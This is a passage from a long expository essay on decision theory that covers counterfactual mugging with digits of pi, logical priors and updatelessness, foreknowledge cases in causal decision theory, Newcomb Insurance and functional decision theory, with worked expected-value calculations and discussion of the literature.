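### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says the digit is 8 and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. For an agent that hasn't calculated the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. Once the agent knows the digit is 8, paying only loses $100.

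With the coin, the agent could at least say that the other result might have happened, but an odd 10,000th digit is a contradiction. Nesov thought it a mistake to treat this difference as important, and his original puzzle partly supports him, because its coin was deterministic. A commenter made a similar point in 2012 with a safe whose combination is the answer to a hard sum. Someone who can't do the sum doesn't know what is in the safe, and her ignorance feels the same whether she thinks of it as ignorance about the safe or about the arithmetic.

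However, one of Nesov's readers noticed that Omega could look up the digit first and approach people only when the answer suited it. The agent therefore has more reason to doubt Omega's fairness than it had with the coin.

### What would the agent do if an odd digit were even?

When the bet is on a coin, Omega can predict the agent by running an accurate model of it and telling the model that it has lost. An agent that calculates the digit for itself is harder to predict, because no announcement can make it calculate wrongly.

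Nesov illustrated this with the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose the agent's policy is to calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If Omega simply runs a model of this agent, the model calculates that the digit is odd and outputs a decision to pay, so Omega awards the $10,000. If the digit had been even, the agent would have refused to pay. Before the calculation, this policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than that of honest payment.

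Nesov's Omega finds the step in the agent's program that reports whether the digit is odd, replaces the true answer with the false one, and sees what the altered program does. The altered program refuses, so the agent gets nothing. Nesov called this alteration "surgery". He thought Omega did the same thing in the original puzzle, replacing the agent's knowledge that the coin landed heads with the belief that it landed tails.

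One reader asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the distant digit, and how Omega would work out what somebody would do if 0 were odd. The reader concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because Omega's answer would depend on the details of its program. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to produce whichever answer Omega rewarded. The reader made an exception for the question of what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even, because Omega can answer that by running the agent on that message.

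In defence, Nesov argued that an agent's knowledge of the 10,000th digit enters its program at one place, where Omega can change it without disturbing much else. Knowledge that 1 is odd is spread through nearly everything the agent does, so changing it would be much harder, though he thought the same idea applied. Another exchange suggests that even small alterations can be ambiguous. If 3 × 3 were 8, somebody using long multiplication would get 38 for 13 × 3, but a machine working in binary might get something else. Nesov thought it was meaningless to ask what 13 × 3 would be without saying which 3 × 3 in the system had changed.

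Wei Dai suggested that the puzzle might be about an agent's uncertainty over its own program. When the parity check returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the altered copy that Omega is running. It can still believe that arithmetic could not have been different and have a reason to pay. This resembles the earlier argument that an agent might be Omega's simulation, and it has the same limitation.

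### A calculator that is probably right

In early 2011, Nesov separated calculating a fact from observing evidence of it. His post *Counterfactual Calculation and Observational Knowledge* describes a test on whether Q, a number given by a complicated formula, is even. The agent can't work out Q and considers odd and even equally likely. It types the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time, which shows "even". Omega then asks the agent what to write on the answer sheet in the case where the same calculator, given the same formula, showed "odd".

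One answer is "even", because the parity of Q does not depend on the calculator and the agent is now 99% sure that Q is even. If the display had shown "odd", the calculator would almost certainly have been wrong.

The rival answer is "odd". To see why, suppose the agent tries two formulas 100 times each, one whose value is even and one whose value is odd.

| Value of the formula | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
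|---|---|---|
| Even | 99 times | 1 time |
| Odd | 1 time | 99 times |

An agent that sees "even" gives Omega an instruction covering every trial of that formula in which the display showed "odd". A policy of saying "even" gets the single "odd" trial of the even formula right and all 99 "odd" trials of the odd formula wrong. A policy of saying "odd" gets 99 of these 100 trials right. The instruction "even" is therefore correct 99% of the times the agent gives it, but on only 1% of the trials it affects.

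An updating agent counts the occasions, because it asks what is true given what it has seen, whereas an updateless agent counts the sheets, weighted by its prior, and answers "odd". The updateless agent learns from the display which trial it is in, but this gives it no reason to disregard the trials of a formula whose value is odd.

If the agent had instead proved that Q was even, with no chance of error, it could give the odd formula no weight, and "even" would be the right answer on either count. But people make mistakes in calculation too, so a person who does a long sum in her head is in effect reading the answer off a fairly reliable device. It is hard to say how reliable a device must be for its output to count as a proof.

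### Why it can pay not to think

Wei Dai returned to the subject in March 2012 with *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega finds that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it gives the paperclip agent control of a universe that could produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staple agent would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

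Before either agent knows the digit, both should want to exchange control. The exchange would give the paperclip agent an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10. But once it has checked the digit, handing over control leaves it with no paperclips. Wei Dai asked whether the staple agent could fairly demand the exchange and, if so, how much ignorance an agent must pretend to have, since it might also once have agreed to deals that depended on whether 1 + 1 was 2. His practical example was two people jointly building an AI who must decide whether to set the weights of their goals now or let the machine set them later, when it can work out more of the consequences.

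One commenter at first thought the paperclip agent should keep control. An agent that sees a coin land heads has different information from the agent that would have seen tails, so a plan they share can't rely on either result. But every agent that can calculate the digit gets the same answer, so a shared plan may use it. The other side replied that if Omega explained the game before the agent could calculate the digit, and let it rewrite itself, it would surely become an agent that hands over control. The commenter then noticed that learning the digit seemed to lower the value of the game whichever way it turned out, and changed position several times. Both sides admitted to being confused.

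The same is true of Nesov's version. An agent that would refuse to pay after calculating the digit should turn down a free, fast computer, just as it should avoid hearing the result of the coin toss before it answers.

### Should an agent keep its old probabilities for arithmetic?

A week later, Vladimir Slepnev turned the exchange into an argument for paying, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Suppose an AI has to write a program, P, that will face Omega, and the AI will receive whatever P wins or loses. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but P will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked. Writing a P that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on unknown digits at all will accept, so it will write a P that pays even when the result is as obvious to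 P as 2 + 2 = 4.

The AI should behave like P if a decision theory should do what it would have bound itself to do. Slepnev concluded that an updateless agent would need a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it fixes at the outset and never revises when choosing policies. He found this startling because the agent would have to accept bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

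Slepnev's argument shows that the AI has good reason to build a program that pays. It doesn't show that P, if it could choose freely, would have any reason of its own to pay. In that respect P is like Parfit's traveller once he is home. The argument is still awkward for anyone who accepts UDT's reasons for paying after a coin toss, because those reasons seem to apply here unchanged.

One commenter tried to explain why they might not. An agent using UDT starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and from an ordinary observation it learns only where in that collection it is. From a mathematical result, it can learn that part of the collection was never possible, which changes the value of the strategy. The commenter didn't know how to weigh the view from before the calculation against the view from after it, but thought the answer in this puzzle was probably not to pay.

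That suggests a compromise in which the agent updates on its calculations but not on its observations. It would pay after losing a bet on a coin flip but refuse to pay after losing one on a digit it had calculated. It wouldn't have to care about impossible worlds, but it would still pay up to $4,950 to avoid doing a calculation before answering Omega. It would also have to decide whether reading a calculator counts as an observation or a calculation.

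A commenter called jacobt sharpened the earlier problem of definition. If the digit is odd and the agent checks it, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even. The discussion produced a possible solution, in which Omega could compare proofs about what the agent would do and go by the shorter one. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But if the agent's program is plainly written to pay on an even digit, the first proof takes a few lines, while the second has to include the calculation of the digit to reach a contradiction.

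Someone asked what would happen if the digit had an unexpectedly short proof. The agent might then lose the prize because of a fact about pi that it couldn't control. One reply was that a logical coin only works as a coin when its result is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If Omega used "1 = 1", nobody would have agreed to the bet, so there would be no promise to honour. This is a sensible reply to Wei Dai's question about 1 + 1, but it makes the right answer depend on how hard the sum is and who is doing it.

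### Building a logical prior

Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and described the results in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). Most of the ideas came from him and Paul Christiano. They wanted an agent that would pay when Omega based its offer on a digit of pi, but would calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it.

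Their first attempt built theories one axiom at a time, randomly adding either a statement or its negation and checking only that the result had no *short* proof of a contradiction. This would allow theories with contradictions nobody has noticed yet. But the process could not continue if it reached a theory where adding the statement and adding its negation each produced a short proof of a contradiction.

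Next they gave each complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency check. A would imply B, in the sense Omega needs, if the best theory containing both had the same quality as the best theory containing A. But arithmetic is compatible with the claim that it is consistent and also with the denial of that claim. Both combinations have a quality of 1, so by this definition arithmetic would imply both the claim and its denial.

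Their last attempt developed the idea about short proofs. Generate proofs at random, with short ones more likely, and throw out the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "if X, then Y" is an arrow from X to Y, and there are arrows from false statements as well as true ones. The probability that an act brings a certain payoff is then

P(payoff u given act a) = P(an arrow runs from a to u) / P(an arrow runs from a to any payoff)

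The method needs only valid proofs, so it also works in an inconsistent theory. An agent can therefore give half its weight to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and half to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", and use the weighted average to decide.

An agent that always gave the two theories equal weight would take a favourable straight bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev therefore borrowed another of Wei Dai's ideas and had the agent choose which program to run next, rather than choose an answer. For a straight bet, the best program calculates the digit and accepts only if the bet would win. When Omega links the payments, the best program pays when asked. Slepnev gave the result a fractional version number, UDT1.5, because it might prove wrong.

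### Why no agreed account followed

Nobody had a satisfactory general account of impossible alternatives for such an algorithm to use. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* noted that evaluating a policy the agent will not adopt requires conditioning on a statement with probability zero, which makes the usual formula for conditional probability 0/0. One could instead suppose the false statement true and change other beliefs to fit, but then someone has to say which laws of logic fail and how far the effects spread. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure these questions were meaningful.

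Yudkowsky and Soares were more confident. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. FDT therefore also needs an account of what would follow if the procedure returned an output other than the one it actually returns. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) called this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians do this without knowing which of the two is impossible. Reasoning about a digit seems considerably harder for an agent that has already calculated it and knows the alternative is impossible.

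*Embedded Agency*, first published by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant in 2018, lists "logical updatelessness", the combination of UDT with logical uncertainty, among the open problems of decision theory and gives several reasons why it is hard. One is that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent starts with a prior over mathematics and conditions on each theorem it proves, the prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis to settle on. As the agent proves more theorems, its beliefs fluctuate instead of approaching reasonable values.

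Demski and Garrabrant also show that an agent can choose badly when it reasons from false statements about itself. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and looks for proofs of what each choice would bring. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, one can prove the statement. So P is provable, and an agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

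The workshop's method was meant to avoid spurious proofs by favouring short ones, since a "natural" proof of an act's consequences doesn't have to simulate the whole agent. But according to *Embedded Agency*, spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the agent replaced a simple world with a complicated one that behaved exactly the same way, the shortest proof could well be spurious. This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on proof length alone.

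Another problem with UDT is that it leaves the choice of policy to the agent's earlier self, which knows less, has done less thinking and has more options to compare. If an agent can learn any one of 20 things and has two acts available, it needs to compare only two acts once it has learned one of them. Before that, it must choose among 2^20 policies, or more than a million. UDT also assumes that the earlier self can foresee every situation, although new possibilities often occur to people only as they think.

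### What later work has settled

The most important advance was a way to assign the probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues treated mathematical statements as shares whose prices are the agent's probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises the condition the prices must meet: while a slow process goes on proving theorems, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that is practical to compute) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can thus have a sensible probability for a digit of pi before calculating it, and revise that probability as it thinks.

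Logical induction supplies the even odds that Nesov's agent needs at the start. It doesn't by itself determine whether the agent should keep using them after the probability of "even" has risen to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues list answering questions about impossible alternatives as a separate requirement for a theory of logical uncertainty.

One attempt to fill this gap used universal inductors, which form beliefs without being shown any theorems. Such an inductor was meant to stay unsure about a digit of pi, so that it could stand in for the earlier self. According to *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, this failed because these inductors favour sequences that a short program can produce. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it usually needs a longer one. A powerful inductor therefore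 comes to expect the true digit, even if it doesn't know that it is doing arithmetic, and won't agree to the bet.

Demski offered a different logical prior for UDT1.5 in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016). Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define rational choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient and that repeatedly face decisions such as bets on digits of pi. This improves on theories that assume the agent has already done every calculation, but it covers repeated decisions, and Nesov's agent meets Omega only once.

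*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows more directly from Slepnev's argument about the program P. It studies when an agent that maximizes expected utility will preserve its own way of choosing over time, and sketches results for several versions of UDT. Earlier work required the agent to prove that its later choices would be good, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. *Understanding Trust* lets the agent use probabilities instead. The results bear on whether an agent would want its later self to keep paying, but an agent that has worked out the digit still needs some account of the impossible case in which it would have won.

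## 2012–2022: results foretold before the toss, and bets on the predictor's accuracy

A landed coin and a digit of pi are settled before anyone offers a bet on them, but an agent might also learn the result of a toss that hasn't happened yet. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* (2008), Schwarz imagines a time traveller who has seen all of today's fair coin tosses and truthfully reports that every one lands tails. He then offers the agent a game in which it tosses a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails.

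At the coin's even odds, tossing is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = +$0.50. Given what the agent knows, however, tossing is worth −$1. Declining is worth $0, so the agent should apparently decline.

Schwarz points out that whichever option the agent settles on, the other looks better, because the time traveller has seen only the tosses that actually take place. If the agent declines, there is no toss of its coin for him to have seen, and the coin might just as well have landed heads, so the agent can think it has turned down a game worth 50 cents. If the agent tosses, it knows it is about to lose a dollar.

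Some versions of CDT reproduce this instability exactly. Let c be the agent's probability that it will toss. Tossing brings −$1 if the agent is in fact going to toss, and would have been worth $0.50 if it isn't, so

V(toss) = c × (−$1) + (1 − c) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $1.50 × c

This is positive when c is below one third. An agent should therefore toss if it expects to decline, and decline if it expects to toss. Schwarz finds this result in the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Sobel, and Joyce. David Lewis's formula avoids this result because it values tossing by how confident the agent would be of heads if it tossed, and that confidence would be very low. Schwarz doesn't say which theory is right, since he thinks that depends on one's judgement about the game.

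### Chance and credence

The two sums use different kinds of probability. The chance of heads is a fact about the coin and the toss, and for a fair coin it is 1/2. An agent's credence in heads is how confident the agent is that the coin will land heads. Normally credence should match chance, so an agent who knows that the chance is 1/2 and nothing else relevant should have a credence of 1/2.

Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle and made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, which is direct information about how a chance process turns out, such as a report from a time traveller or a crystal ball. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011, in print 2012) quotes Lewis's view that ignoring such evidence would be an "obvious blunder". If an agent learns that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses, its credence in heads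 on the next toss shouldn't stay at 1/2.

Lewis was much less sure how such an agent should act. In 1981 he set these cases aside, saying he had no firm views on them and found them much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. He explained why in a 1982 letter that Rabinowicz published in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009). Suppose you could spend everything you have on armour, which would greatly improve your chances in a coming battle but leave you a pauper if you lived. You learn, through trustworthy news from the future, that you will survive, but not whether you bought the armour. Lewis had "no idea" whether it was rational to buy it.

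In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't affect what is in the opaque box, so a causal theorist can treat the contents as fixed and compare the two acts. The armour, however, affects your survival, which is what the news is about. If you treat your survival as fixed, you ignore what the armour might do for you, but if you use only the chances, you ignore trustworthy evidence. Lewis thought that even people who take both boxes might find this puzzling, and he did not think the appeal of keeping the money was just one-boxing reasoning again.

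### Price's argument for following the evidence

Price tries to show that Lewis's views on chance conflict with his causal decision theory. In his example, God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Based on the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails is worth $25. Satan then adds, truthfully, that when this agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Given that information, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails is worth $49.50.

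If the agent has to bet, its credence in heads should be 1%, so by Lewis's own rule about inadmissible evidence it should choose tails. If the agent can also decline, Satan's information concerns what happens on the condition that it bets, and Lewis insisted that CDT must not weight outcomes by probabilities conditional on the agent's own act. Price concludes that a CDT agent must then use the even odds and choose heads. But the bet is free, so nobody has a reason to decline it, and it would be strange if adding a useless option changed which side the agent should choose. Lewis must therefore accept this oddity, abandon his rule about evidence, or abandon CDT.

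The weak point seems to be the claim that only the even odds are left. Suppose the coin is tossed whether or not the agent bets, with even odds if it declines, and let b be the agent's probability that it will bet. Its overall credence in heads is then 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b). Tails is the better bet when this credence is below one third, which happens once b exceeds about 0.34. An agent offered a free bet should be almost certain that it will accept, so a CDT agent can choose tails without using any probability conditional on its act.

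This reply doesn't cover another of Price's cases. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. According to Satan's crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of people who take both, so the agent's confidence in tails depends on what it decides. A causal theorist still takes both boxes, because the coin would land the same way whatever the agent did.

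Price rejects that assumption, starting from a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert that takes all available evidence into account. On this view, a reliable crystal ball shows that the chances aren't what they seemed, and that tails is more likely if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. People ordinarily think that causing something involves making it more likely, so by taking one box the agent helps to cause tails. CDT then recommends the same choice as EDT. Price says the same about the original Newcomb's problem, where the choice would affect the predictor's earlier act.

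An obvious objection comes from the smoking lesion story, which Price tells with a gene in place of the lesion. Price agrees that nobody can get rid of the gene by giving up cigarettes, but he replies that an agent who knows her own desires can already tell whether she has the urge to smoke. Once she takes that into account, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene.

Price also allows people to keep the older concepts of chance and cause, so long as they act on the evidence when it diverges from those concepts. Causal theorists dispute that condition. They can let a crystal ball tell them how a coin will land without agreeing that they should perform an act merely because it would be good news. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, illustrates the difference with two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister, where one contains a toy and the other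 a lump of coal. An oracle says that whichever present you put a decorative sticker on contains the toy. Putting it on your own present would be excellent news, but it wouldn't change what Santa has packed. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on hers, a friend who could see inside both presents would think she had wasted her money, whichever one held the toy.

### Whether the toss happens anyway

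Gallow's answer to the foreknowledge cases depends on whether the agent's choice affects the event the oracle has foreseen. In his simplest example, someone will toss a fair coin whatever the agent does. A bet costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and the oracle says the coin will land tails. If heads is given its 50% chance, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = +$25. Some philosophers have thought that CDT therefore requires the agent to accept.

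Gallow argues that it needn't. CDT judges an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. If you refuse a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would naturally say that you would have won if you had bet, even though the chance of winning was only a half. Betting wouldn't have affected the coin, so you hold the actual result fixed when you imagine betting. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows the coin will land tails should think that it would lose $50 by betting, so it should refuse, whatever it expects to do.

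Rabinowicz had made much the same point in his 1982 reply to Lewis. In one of his examples, an agent can bet that two coins will match. The first coin has an even chance of heads and is tossed whether or not the agent bets. The second lands heads one time in three and is tossed only if the agent bets. Beforehand, the chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. Suppose the agent declines and the first coin lands heads. Had the agent bet, the first coin would still have landed heads, but the second coin's result was never settled, so the chance of winning would have been 1/3.

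Schwarz's time traveller offers a game with only the second kind of coin. Gallow's closest equivalent has a black coin that lands heads two times in three and a white one that lands tails two times in three. The agent must toss one of them. If the agent tosses the black coin, they win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If they toss the white coin, they win and lose nothing. The oracle says that whichever coin the agent tosses will land tails.

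If the agent tosses the black coin, it loses $90 and would have done better with the white one. If it tosses the white coin, the oracle's news was about that coin, so the black one would still have had its usual odds, and tossing it would have been worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30. A CDT agent that thinks it will toss the black coin with probability c therefore values doing so at $30 − $120 × c, which is positive only when c is below a quarter. As in Schwarz's game, CDT favours whichever act the agent thinks it won't perform.

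The armour case is unstable in the opposite direction, because whichever choice the agent makes, it will be confident that it was right. Gallow supposes that the chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it, and values life at 10 and the savings at 1. An agent that has decided to buy values buying at 10 and not buying at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, since the armour is very likely what saves it. An agent that has decided not to buy values buying at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying at 11, because it is going to survive anyway. Buying is better if the agent thinks it is more than 20% likely to buy, and worse if it thinks the chance is below 20%.

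Gallow doesn't think that what is rational should depend in this way on what the agent expects to do. But he argues that CDT faces the same problem without any news from the future, as when Death predicts whether a man will flee to Damascus or Aleppo, so foreknowledge doesn't create it. This is a good defence against Lewis's worry that foreknowledge is especially hard, but it doesn't answer the armour question. For the time traveller's game, declining still seems the better advice, because everyone who trusts him and tosses anyway loses a dollar, and the 50 cents that a person gives up by declining is the value of a toss that never happens.

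Knowing what you will do isn't an excuse for doing it. If the oracle says that you will take $1 when you could have $100, Gallow thinks you should still take the $100. If you do, you will discover that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what it said. He contrasts this with his first coin case, where refusing to bet gives you no reason to doubt that the coin will land tails.

### Newcomb Insurance

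An agent can also be offered a bet on whether a predictor foresaw its choice. Arif Ahmed used such a bet against CDT in his 2014 book in defence of EDT, and Schwarz (2021) discusses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* under its original name, Newcomb Insurance. The agent first takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one, which is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before anyone opens it, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the predictor foresaw its choice.

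| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated chooser starts with the last decision. By then it is nearly sure that the predictor was right, so it will bet "right". It treats that bet as fixed and compares the first and third plans. If it thinks the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth $125 and taking two is worth $25. If it thinks the predictor expected two, taking one box is worth −$75 and taking two is worth $25. CDT therefore allows it to take either one box or two, but it then bets "right" either way.

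Each resulting plan is dominated, meaning another plan pays more whatever the predictor expected. Taking one box and betting "right" always pays $50 less than taking two and betting "wrong". Taking two boxes and betting "right" always pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong".

Ahmed criticizes the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows that a particular alternative would make it better off. He thinks that any reason to accept this principle is equally a reason to apply it to a series of choices. Since CDT violates the extended principle, he concludes that CDT's supporters have no good reason to accept the original.

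The dominated plan can still be profitable. If the predictor is almost never wrong, taking one box and betting "right" brings about $125, and EDT recommends doing this. The complaint is that causal theorists criticize people who take one box for passing up a better alternative, but pass one up themselves when there are two decisions.

### Schwarz's defence

Schwarz replies that the original principle is about making the most of the choice in front of you. When the agent chooses its boxes, it can't also choose its later bet, so it should treat that bet much like another person's act. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who betrays her partner can see that mutual cooperation would have been better for her, but she couldn't have brought it about alone. Similarly, an agent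 that takes one box can't bring about "two boxes, bet 'wrong'" just by taking the other box too, because it would still bet "right".

For the same reason, Schwarz denies that the agent will regret its first choice. It might wish it had taken both boxes, so that it could now bet that the predictor was wrong and make $175. But if it had taken both, it would now be confident that the predictor had expected it to.

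Schwarz admits it remains puzzling that the agent would not carry out the plan it would have chosen. Unlike the partners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the earlier and later agent want the same thing. The agent also learns nothing unexpected between its two decisions, whereas in counterfactual mugging it learns the coin's result between planning and acting. His explanation is that choosing a plan means controlling both acts at once, which this agent can never do.

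In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz explores how large the gap can be by letting the agent decide how many boxes to take with a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. He holds that an agent may choose an option only if no other looks better once it has settled on that one. He calls such an option an equilibrium and thinks the agent should choose the best equilibrium. When the agent chooses a whole plan, the only equilibrium is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The opaque box is then as likely to be full as empty, so the plan is worth 0.5 × $125 + 0.5 × $25 = $75. When the agent makes the two choices separately, it should take one box and bet "right", which brings $125.

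So this agent does $50 better if it can't choose both acts together, and it should refuse an offer to bind itself. In the one-sentence dialogue, an updating agent would pay up to $450 to be bound. According to Schwarz, controlling the plan harms the agent here because it changes what the predictor foresees, and so what is in the box. People who find dynamic consistency intuitive normally assume that being able to plan doesn't worsen an agent's options.

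The failure also depends on which version of CDT the agent follows. A more permissive version lets it choose any equilibrium, including a worse one, so it may toss the coin and bet "wrong" as planned. Schwarz proves that under this version an agent can usually carry out a plan it could rationally have chosen. He can't rule out exceptions in unusual cases where the agent doesn't know what it would do later.

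Gallow raised a harder case in the comments on the second post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. The box that the predictor expects the agent to end up with is empty, the next one holds $100, and the remaining one holds a bill for $100. Let x be the agent's probability of keeping its first box. Keeping it is worth $100 × x − $100, while exchanging it is worth $100 × x − $60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so a CDT agent pays the $60. The predictor has foreseen this, so the agent ends up with an empty box and loses $60. An agent that kept its first box, as predicted, would also have found it empty but would have saved the $60.

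Schwarz answered that the agent has no rational first choice here and should remain undecided. He said it should then keep its box if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision ends, but conceded that it has to exchange the box if the predictor can. He called the case "still worrying". The case is more damaging to CDT than Newcomb Insurance, where an agent that chooses step by step gets $125. Here the agent can foresee that it will pay for an exchange that leaves it with nothing.

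Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces such losses to how CDT treats the evidence an act provides. When choosing, a CDT agent ignores what its choice would reveal about things it can't affect, but once it has chosen, it uses that evidence in its next decision. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies to the broader argument that EDT is better because EDT agents earn more in Newcomb problems. He describes another case with a series of choices, in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents, and points out that for almost any pair of theories, some cases favour one and some favour the other.

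## 2017–2026: is paying rational, or only what a committed agent does?

If every decision theory does badly in some cases, ranking them by results requires saying which cases count. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed counting only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in that problem, and not on how it reaches its decisions. They knew of no fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses to CDT or EDT. They explained this by saying that an FDT agent, after learning a result, acts as it would have committed itself to act beforehand. Critics have replied that this shows at most that it is good to be such an agent, and that the act itself can still be irrational.

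### What an FDT agent does with an observation

An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes whatever the agent has observed as an input. *Functional Decision Theory* contrasts this with the way a CDT agent handles an observation x. The CDT agent conditions on x and then asks what each act would cause. The FDT agent keeps the probabilities it started with and uses x only to tell which output of the function it is now choosing. In symbols, with V for utility,

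CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V given x and do(act = a)]

FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V given do(FDT(x) = a)]

Here "do" means setting a quantity to a chosen value and letting whatever depends on it change. Under CDT, the effects of the act change, and under FDT, so does any accurate prediction of the function's output.

The paper illustrates this with a variant of Drescher's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. Box A holds the usual $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that the agent sees a full box B, and that it would have taken the $1,000 if B had been empty. For an FDT agent, the two possible outputs for the input "full" are worth

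V(leave the $1,000) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

V(take both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so it leaves the $1,000. Both sums include cases where box B is empty, although the agent is looking at a full one. (One formula in the paper does list "full" as a condition, but the figures come out this way only if the agent doesn't condition on it.) An agent that conditioned first would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

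By the same formula, an FDT agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, because after hearing "tails" it still gives heads its original weight of one half. The paper doesn't include this problem among its nine dilemmas.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several reasons for calling such choices rational. Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000, and if binding oneself is rational, predictably acting as if bound should be rational too. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B, whereas an FDT agent never expects to lose by looking. They say both arguments get their force from the fact that FDT agents end up with more utility. They also object that CDT doesn't endorse its own use, because a CDT agent given the chance would rewrite itself to handle future problems of this kind differently. Some causal theorists accept this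 and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses, which is partly a choice of terminology.

They acknowledge that FDT can require an agent to accept a large, certain loss. In one of their cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from nine in 10,000 of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If she made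 the mistake with eleven in 10,000, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay.

### Schwarz's referee report

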